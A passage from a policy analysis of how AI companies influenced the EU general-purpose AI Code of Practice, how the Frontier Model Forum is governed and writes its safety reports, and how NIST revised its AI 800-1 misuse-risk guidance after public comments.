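The most consequential request concerned outside evaluation. Microsoft argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that qualified assessors were scarce, and that the science of evaluation was immature. It wanted the code to encourage outside evaluation before release only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked enough in-house expertise, and qualified assessors were available. Under this proposal, a frontier developer with a strong internal team would never have been expected to let outsiders test a model before release.

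Under the final code, a developer must bring in independent evaluators even if it has a strong internal team. There are two exceptions: the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or an early search finds nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. If the search fails, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must also give evaluators adequate access, time and computing power, and may not record or analyse their test runs without permission.

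The companies mostly did not get what they wanted on this provision. The two exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions, but that does not show that Microsoft obtained them. Some exceptions must already have existed in March, before Microsoft sent its paper, because the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the third draft that month for making it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment.

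AI companies got more of what they wanted on the list of risks. The second draft distinguished systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks, which they could consider. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged among the additional risks, and the third draft moved it there. The final code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other systemic risks. They must therefore consider it, but can conclude that it is not a systemic risk of their model.

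This change can be defended on legal grounds, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler model can discriminate too. Microsoft made a similar argument about manipulation, saying that it was not specific to those capabilities and depended on how a company deployed the model, but the chairs kept manipulation on the list. They seem to have judged each risk separately instead of accepting the companies' reading of the Act as a whole.

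The rules on public disclosure are weak, though it is unclear who weakened them. The second draft had a separate commitment on public transparency, which became one measure within a commitment on documentation in the final code. Developers must publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The AI Office receives the full reports, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The CAIDP, a non-profit that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft dramatically limited transparency. Microsoft objected in its paper to some details that companies would have to document, partly to protect trade secrets, but it did not ask for changes to the public summaries.

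The code also became shorter, with its safety and security part going from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final version. The second draft had "key performance indicators" for checking whether a company had carried out each measure. The chairs expected to make these more detailed, but the final code has none. Microsoft had asked for a simpler text. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry publication, had also called for a simpler code that was clear, practical and proportionate. Merging commitments need not remove any duties, but removing the indicators makes it harder to show that a company has broken a commitment.

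Copyright was even more contentious, according to a non-profit representative who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. Earlier drafts would have required due diligence on the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, and Google and Microsoft objected. The third draft changed this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

None of these matches proves that a company caused a change. The chairs had hundreds of other comments, faced what they called "challenging legal constraints", and worked for a Commission that had promised to apply the Act in an innovation-friendly way. Tracing a change to a company would require the workshop minutes or the chairs' notes on why they made it. But the drafts moved several times in the direction companies wanted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had welcomed the stricter rules on outside assessment, found that the third draft's safeguards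 were "considerably diluted from the first draft". This movement meets one of the three tests for capture, but the evidence on the other two, harm to the public interest and the industry's responsibility for it, is weaker.

The companies' existing safety practices may have shaped the code more than their lobbying did. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on those practices. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had feared that policies such as Anthropic's would be used this way. Under the final code, each developer writes a safety framework, sets its own risk tiers and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own rule. The code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. The chairs partly corrected for this by requiring developers in many cases to meet the "state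 of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 that had signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They included the larger technology companies Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI. The other 12 were smaller firms: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. Most of these 12 are unlikely to have a model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

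xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions were overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and in July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the final code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Apple, which was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, has not signed either, and neither have the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

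The code is voluntary, but the European Commission promised signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and more predictability for them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Enforcement and the next version

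The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins a year later, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool. The chairs had asked for such a dedicated channel when they finished the code.

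Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA called for full enforcement of the code. The groups pointed out that the code's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check them. The chairs had made a related recommendation in 2025, to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

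Companies still have a part in applying the code. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it coherently. Many of the code's duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so an agreed interpretation could matter as much as an amendment. Having the AI Office as chair is a safeguard, but civil society groups cannot join as signatories because they do not provide models.

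The chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years. In October 2026 the European Commission was still issuing guidance on the July 2025 text. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk, and includes a checklist. Guidance like this can make the code more precise without reopening negotiations with the companies.

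A formal European standard for general-purpose models is further away. Article 40 of the AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) says the Commission must request standards for high-risk systems and can "as applicable" request them for general-purpose models too. In May 2026, the Commission's FAQ described the standards then being drafted as specifically for high-risk systems. No committee was therefore drafting a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so there were no company members to count.

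The Commission's October 2026 proposal on standardisation could open such work to standards developers besides the recognised European ones, according to The Brussels Times, though it is unclear whether an association of AI companies would qualify. If the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standard under the current rules, the drafting would pass from independent chairs to a more closed committee like JTC 21.

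## The Frontier Model Forum

Since 2023, some of the companies that train general-purpose models have published shared safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that they fund and run. No European committee is yet writing a standard for these models.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they said it would support safety research, identify best practices and set up secure ways for companies to share information with one another and with governments. A fourth aim, helping to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, is no longer among its mandates.

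### Who pays and who governs

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum does not, according to its *Our mission*. Its money comes from members' fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Even $3 million is less than the EU's grants to the four Annex III organisations.

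The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme financed by the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The fund has paid for tests of dangerous capabilities, including a set of 322 questions on practical virology. The Forum can therefore influence how people measure risk as well as how companies respond to it.

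Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, and an operating board of company representatives oversees it. The annual report published in December 2025 lists six directors.

| Director | Post |
|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs, Anthropic |
| Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
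| Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance, Meta |
| Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer, Microsoft |
| Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy, OpenAI |

Judging by their titles, at least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, dealing with governments on their employer's behalf. They oversee the technical reports, which draw on the companies' specialists.

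The founders had planned for some outside influence. They promised to set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months", with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Neither the annual report nor the governance page mentions such a board.

### Who can join

The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Forum now defines it more loosely, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model widely deployed for at least 12 months. It chose this wording so that companies slightly behind the leaders could take part.

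A member of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* page set further conditions in June 2025. A company had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It also had to support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years. An outsider can check whether a company has published its guidelines, but the Forum's pages on membership and governance describe no procedure for suspending a member that stops following them.

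The Forum had six members in June 2026. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later, the Forum's home page showed only the four founders, omitting Amazon and Meta, which the Forum had publicly welcomed as members in May 2024. The home page was still promoting a report from April 2025, so it was probably out of date. By September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, had no notice of either company leaving, so six remains the best-supported number. Neither list of members includes xAI, Mistral AI or DeepSeek.

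### How the Forum writes its texts

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Four of the reports, released between April and August 2025, explain how companies carry out their frontier AI frameworks. In these policies, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

The work takes place in four groups, on biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks. Outsiders seem to have had the largest part in biology, where company and external biosafety experts met regularly. Their meetings informed three briefs, including the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), on when a model's biological capabilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. The Forum also seeks out researchers and policymakers for its work on frameworks, and on its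 *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page it promises "careful review" before publication. But consultation does not give outsiders a vote, and the two reports discussed below do not name their authors or reviewers.

Both reports invite comments by email, but only after publication, so the public had no draft to object to. By contrast, anyone could read three drafts of the EU code, and even JTC 21 holds a public Enquiry. Both reports are free, unlike most ISO standards.

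### A report on outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, published on 4 August 2025, is an example of the Forum's guidance. It covers when a developer should let outsiders test a model, a question on which companies and their critics often disagree.

The Forum describes three purposes for outside assessment. An assessor can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the results support the company's conclusion that the model is safe. An assessor can also test the model with different methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. Finally, an assessor can contribute expertise the developer lacks, such as virology, to its internal tests.

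Much of the advice is sensible and specific, and a company setting up its first outside assessment could learn a good deal from it. A team repeating a test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Reviewers should ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. They should also watch for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

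The Forum leaves the main decisions to each company. Developers use outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and should give them only the minimum information necessary. The Forum allows "open-ended assessment", a form of independent testing, to involve the developer's own staff if they are independent enough of the teams that normally run the tests.

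Suppose a developer's model scores just below the developer's threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer pays one outside biologist to spend three days reading its test designs, but doesn't let the biologist use the model. It releases the model the following week.

The Forum's report describes reviewing test designs, without rerunning the tests, as one form of assessment, so an auditor using the report would have little objection to a company that did only this. The Forum also advises that models approaching a threshold "might benefit" from independent testing, so the auditor could say that the company had ignored a suggestion. This would not be a breach, because the report sets no requirements.

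The EU code would give the same auditor much more to work with. It requires independent evaluation, with only two exceptions, and evaluators must have adequate access and time. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, but three days without the model would be hard to defend as adequate.

Five of the Forum's six members, all except Meta, have signed the code and so accepted a stricter duty from the Commission's experts than their own association recommends. The Forum may recommend less because its report is meant to describe the practices of all six companies, which makes it hard to go beyond what the least willing of them does. It also may not have been trying to set requirements. It describes the report as covering "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and adds that no such standards exist yet.

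### Risk compared with what?

Members also differ on how much risk is acceptable. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* surveyed their frameworks in June 2025. All six frameworks covered at least two of three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems acting autonomously in dangerous ways. Each also used two kinds of threshold. A model reaches the first when it has a capability that could enable extreme harm, and the second determines whether the company's safeguards are good enough for it to continue training the model or release it.

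The companies disagreed about what to compare a model's risk with. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023, or measure how much risk its model adds beyond the risk from other existing tools.

| Company | How its framework treated the baseline in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Looks for a material increase over publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | Uses a fixed 2023 baseline before safeguards; may reconsider the required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
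| Google | May make its measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce |
| Microsoft | Considers the increase over available tools, including models anyone can download |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without comparable protection, under several conditions |

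The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is released. In a made-up example, five companies plan to release models one after another, and each will hold back a model that raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon by more than two percentage points. Each model raises that chance by 1.5 points compared with the tools already available. If the companies compare each model with the tools available at the time, all five pass, and the chance rises by 7.5 points in total. If they use a fixed baseline from before the first release, the second model fails because the total increase has reached three points.

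The Forum calls this problem "risk creep". It also gives the case against a fixed baseline, which could hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead. It leaves the question open but says companies would benefit from a more harmonised approach. One option it mentions is for developers to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and to share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible.

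The Forum writes that deciding which risks are worth taking for the benefits requires public debate, input from diverse stakeholders and appropriate governance structures. Critics of industry standards make a similar argument, and the Forum's own board does not provide these.

### Sharing secrets between rivals

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information that they would not want to publish. It covers weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. All members have joined it, according to Meserole, but sharing is voluntary.

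The companies have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The update says this helped them make their models safer, but it gives no numbers or examples of dangers averted. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim, though it is plausible because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's.

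Competitors that exchange information can break antitrust law if they use it to coordinate prices or products, so the Forum set up legal and technical rules to prevent this and to protect intellectual property. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies.

Members have also used the agreement in the Forum's work on best practices, to develop documents and test data on handling biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum hopes to say more about these resources publicly, but expects some of its tools to be too sensitive to release. Some industry practices may therefore develop in documents that outsiders cannot read.

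The Forum's founders wanted to share information with each other, with governments and with others. So far the Forum has reported exchanges only among its members. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up more channels with governments where needed.

On 14 May 2026 the Forum presented its views at a NIST workshop. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish three activities. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority within a set time after something has gone wrong. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum said it had no part in mandatory reporting.

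It advised governments to define reportable incidents precisely, build on institutions that already respond to incidents, and not assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. It also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against rules under which sharing information would accidentally trigger a duty to report.

The last warning has a good reason behind it, since a company's lawyers might advise it not to tell a competitor about a jailbreak if doing so started a legal deadline. But the warning would also suit a company that preferred to discuss its failures with its peers in confidence and tell the authorities as little as possible. A law could avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on how serious the incident was, regardless of whom the company had told.

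The Forum's advice to Congress shows that informing and advocating can be hard to separate. Meserole said the testimony would not advocate specific policy measures, but then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones. The Forum runs one of those channels and also comments on NIST's draft guidance.

### From industry practice to state law

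Following a Forum report is voluntary, but a report can gain legal weight through frontier AI laws in several US states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

The law does not name the Forum or require a developer to adopt any particular practice, but it includes what the industry agrees on in the same list as formal standards. The Forum is an obvious place to look for such agreement, since its members include most of the best-known American frontier developers. It is less clear whether six companies are enough for an "industry consensus", especially since the Forum itself says that their approaches vary.

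*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. California trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. *Trust but Verify* says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A similar clause on standards is therefore likely in those states, though laws with the same design can differ in their wording. The advocacy group ARI (2026) also counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks.

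A practice described in a Forum report can become an enforceable duty. Companies describe what they do, and the Forum publishes it as emerging practice. If a developer then includes the practice in its framework, the state can penalise the developer for breaking the framework. What the state can enforce depends on how the developer words its promise. A developer that says it follows the Forum's guidance on outside assessment has promised almost nothing, because the guidance lets the developer decide the timing, depth and access. An official can check whether the developer kept a more specific promise, such as giving an outside team three weeks with every model that comes close to a threshold.

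Outsiders can examine what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study's premise was that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

A vague industry text can also protect a company. If an official criticises a developer for releasing a model without outside tests, the developer can reply that its industry association recommends such tests only where appropriate. The official could still disagree, but could not cite an agreed industry practice. The EU code's definition of "best practice" creates a similar risk.

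A more formal route opened in 2026, when the US standards developer INCITS began work on INCITS 594, a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. In June, ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. If INCITS completes the standard, developers in California could cite it as a national standard, which would carry more authority than a report by their own association.

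ANSI quoted Meserole in support of the project but did not say who had proposed it. In July, Meserole moderated a session on the subject at ANSI's conference, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers discussed how capability thresholds and the study of possible threats could make up for missing data on frontier risks. Both methods are central to the Forum's 2025 reports, which describe frameworks that began in late 2023 with policies from Anthropic and OpenAI and an introduction to the idea from METR, an independent research organisation.

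Companies wrote policies for themselves, their association compared and explained them, and a standards committee may now start from the same ideas. Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this kind of agenda-setting. But the INCITS project is open to people whom the Forum does not admit, and they can argue for stricter thresholds or a different approach. As at JTC 21, it is unclear whether they have the time and money to do so.

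### Is a private forum good enough?

The Forum's clearest advantage is speed. It published four technical reports in fifteen weeks, while an ISO project can take three years to reach approval. In that time, AI developers may release several generations of models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It describes the frameworks as agile and credits them with concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for testing. A formal committee that started from nothing in 2023 would probably have produced little by 2025.

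The Forum works quickly partly because it leaves out the steps at which outsiders could object, and partly because it doesn't have to get people to agree on a requirement, which is the slowest part of standard-setting. It can describe six answers to the question of baselines in a few pages, whereas a committee writing a standard would have to choose one. The Forum's reports are probably best seen as preparation for standards, because they provide useful material but leave the hard choices to the committee.

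The companies also know more than outsiders about how people try to misuse their models, and publishing the most successful attempts would help other attackers. A confidential group can discuss these cases in detail. This is a strong reason to exchange jailbreaks privately, but it does not apply to most of the Forum's other work. For example, a debate about how long an outside assessor should have with a model would reveal little that could help a terrorist. Governments can handle confidential information too, and Meserole notes that many developers already share it with CAISI, the US centre for AI standards.

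Outsiders have no vote in the Forum, which has been harder to defend since states began to ask developers about industry best practices. Its defenders could still point out that its texts are voluntary and that legislators are free to ignore them. Giving outsiders a vote might also be the wrong remedy, because an association has a right to describe what its members do. The lack of a vote is less of a problem if officials treat the Forum's texts as evidence from an interested party rather than as a neutral standard.

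The Forum also cannot enforce its recommendations. Companies could leave if it tried to punish them, and members may be reluctant to criticise one another because they share an interest in a good reputation. Governments can enforce a company's framework instead, as California does. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three members are planning a separate standards body.

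The Forum could answer some of the criticism without becoming a regulator. It could publish drafts for comment, name the outside experts who review them, and record where members disagree, as it has already done for baselines. It could also appoint the Advisory Board that its founders promised in 2023.

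## NIST's guidance on misuse of AI models

The Frontier Model Forum also comments on drafts by NIST, which is part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the agency cannot fine an AI company or keep a model off the market. It consults the public before it finishes a text.

Outsiders can follow this process fairly closely for one document, NIST AI 800-1, a guide to managing the risk that people will misuse powerful AI models. NIST published two drafts, and several organisations that commented on the first have made public what they asked for.

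### Who can comment

NIST (2024) invited comments on the first draft through the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and accepted them until 9 September 2024. Commenting was free and required no membership. One of the longest comments came from researchers in Oxford. NIST warned commenters that it might have to release their submissions under the Freedom of Information Act.

NIST lists the commenters on some other drafts on its website. One list from 2024 includes Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, as well as the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the office of Tennessee's attorney general and several private individuals. This group is broader than most standards committees.

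NIST's staff alone decide what to change, so neither companies nor consumer groups can vote on a text or block it.

### The consortium

NIST also works with companies and other organisations through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began in February 2024 with more than 200 members. The Frontier Model Forum was one of its founders. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the consortium's members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as state and local governments and non-profits. The consortium supported the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested advanced models and wrote AI 800-1.

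Consortium members can help write guidance before the public sees it. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, commented on NIST's draft profile on generative AI in June 2024 and said it was pleased to take part in developing the same document as a consortium member. SIIA could therefore influence the profile both as a member and by commenting on the draft, while non-members could only comment. The introductions to the two drafts of AI 800-1 do not mention the consortium, so it is unclear whether it had a similar role in that document.

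In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) invited new members to the consortium, now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, described the new name and scope as part of a trend away from safety. The consortium now has six task groups, which cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, the science of measurement, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. The chemical and biological security group revives one from the old consortium, so NIST has not dropped the subject of dangerous misuse.

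Any organisation with relevant technical capabilities can apply. It can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and must sign a cooperative research agreement. NIST screens applicants and admits those with complete applications first come, first served, though the order probably matters little because there is no deadline. A developer can easily show that it has technical capabilities, but this would be harder for a tenants' association worried about automated tenant screening, even though it may know more about the harm.

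NIST has kept more control over sensitive work. The official notice, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, lets NIST alone decide who may join any separate national security research groups. There are good reasons to restrict these groups, but they may discuss some of the questions that matter most to frontier developers.

### Testing agreements

The institute also signed separate agreements with two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models and provided for joint research on testing. NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* in late August 2024, less than two weeks before the comment period for the first draft of AI 800-1 closed.

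Such agreements could affect guidance in two ways. Staff who have tested a model depend less on the developer's account of what it can do, so they can more easily reject a poor argument. But the agreements are voluntary, and an agency that cannot demand access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. There is no evidence that either effect changed AI 800-1. Under the agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI could also talk to the institute regularly without sending a public comment.

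### The first draft

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly applicable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and that are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute responded in July 2024 with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which set out seven objectives and suggested practices for each.

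Before training a model, a developer following the draft would write "threat profiles", each describing who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with which of its capabilities. One profile might describe a small group without laboratory training that wants to make a toxin. The developer would estimate how much the model could help this group compared with other tools available to them, and decide what level of risk would be unacceptable. It would also protect the model from theft, and stop or adjust development if it could not protect the model adequately.

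The developer would then test the model, partly through "red-teaming", in which people play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. The institute recommended teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer. The developer would release the model only if the remaining risk was within its own tolerance. After release, it would watch for misuse, protect outside researchers who reported problems in good faith, and publish regular reports. It would also give details of its risk management to independent people who were free to disclose any failings publicly.

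The draft left each company to decide how much risk was too much, as ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code of practice do.

### The second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) came out on 15 January 2025 and was more than twice as long. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency thanked more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society for their comments on the first draft. It listed five main changes:

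- a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk
- two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse
- more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it
- changes to make the guide more useful to developers of open models, which anyone can download
- advice for other organisations in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

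A line-by-line comparison shows other changes that NIST did not list. Developers no longer had to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, and would instead match suitable safeguards to each dangerous capability they expected. NIST also stopped telling developers to rely on external red teams. Independence became one of several factors to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives.

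Suppose a developer asks virologists from another of its departments to try to get weapons advice out of a new model. Under the 2024 wording, an auditor could say the developer had ignored a plain recommendation to use outsiders. Under the 2025 wording, the developer could reply that it had considered independence but given more weight to expertise.

The advice on disclosure changed in a similar way. The first draft recommended that companies give information about their risk management to independent people who could hold them to account. The second recommended sharing it with other developers, customers and others in the supply chain "as appropriate", to advance the science of AI safety. A competitor may learn a lot from it but has little reason to criticise the company publicly.

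Some changes expanded the guide rather than weakening it. The institute extended its advice on reporting misuse, which had covered only employees and contractors, to the public. It also added post-release tests to the information companies should publish. It kept the advice to halt or adjust development when a model that has to stay confidential is not secure enough.

### Requests and revisions

The Frontier Model Forum (2024) sent a five-page comment on the day the first consultation closed. It praised the draft and asked the institute to say whether it was using a marginal-risk approach, explain what expertise outside experts should have, warn more clearly about the dangers of publishing too much about tests, and distinguish models from the systems built on them.

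No frontier developer is known to have commented on this draft under its own name, so other associations are the best available source for companies' views. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, brings together companies, universities and non-profits that favour open models. Two broader business groups also commented. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted responsibility spread beyond the original developer, and SIIA asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

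Several research groups also submitted comments. The most detailed of these was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, who wrote in their own names. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the think tank IAPS asked for objectives that followed a model's life cycle.

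| Request | Who asked | Revision of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State the marginal-risk approach explicitly | Frontier Model Forum; AI Alliance | Adopted |
| Explain which kinds of expertise count | Frontier Model Forum | No explanation in the main text |
| Warn about the dangers of disclosing too much | Frontier Model Forum | New note on weighing openness against the exposure of sensitive information |
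| Distinguish models from systems | Frontier Model Forum | More advice on testing both, but no definition of the difference in the glossary |
| Cover others in the supply chain | AI Alliance; U.S. Chamber of Commerce; Schuett and colleagues | New section on eight groups |
| Make allowance for open models | AI Alliance; Schuett and colleagues | Adopted, according to NIST |
| Accept that some methods do not exist yet | SIIA; AI Alliance | New footnote saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully |
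| Rely less on risk thresholds and add capability thresholds | Schuett and colleagues | Risk thresholds replaced by matching capabilities to safeguards |
| Mention physical security and existing international commitments | Schuett and colleagues | Both added |
| Specify more exactly which models are covered | Schuett and colleagues | Definition essentially unchanged |
| Ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release | Schuett and colleagues | Not in the main text |
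| Follow the model's life cycle | IAPS | New diagram linking the seven objectives to the life cycle |

NIST fully adopted one of the Forum's four requests, partly adopted two, and did little to address the fourth, which concerned expertise. Of the five main changes NIST listed, three match requests from the AI Alliance and only one clearly matches a request from the Forum. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

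The request the institute did adopt was smaller than it seems. In its first draft, the institute had already advised developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker, including other AI models. The Forum noticed this and mainly wanted the institute to use the term "marginal risk". Both drafts therefore left room for the "risk creep" that the Forum later described. The AI Alliance hoped that an explicit marginal-risk standard would keep the guide practical and proportionate to the real risks.

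The Forum warned that published test questions could help attackers, or could end up in the training data of future models and make the tests useless. It suggested publishing some questions and withholding the rest. The first draft already allowed this, since it asked only for a "representative subset" of the test data. The Oxford researchers, Schuett and colleagues, wanted fuller public reports and also wanted companies to report some information directly to the government. The second draft's new note on sensitive information addresses the Forum's concern, and its longer list of things to publish goes some way toward fuller public reports.

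### How much the comparison can prove

A match between a request and a revision is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, partly because several commenters often wanted the same thing. The Forum, the AI Alliance and the institute could also all have taken the idea of marginal risk from elsewhere. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, had used it in a report on open models that summer. Both the Forum and the AI Alliance cited that report, and the institute and the agency had their own reasons to be consistent, as parts of the same department.

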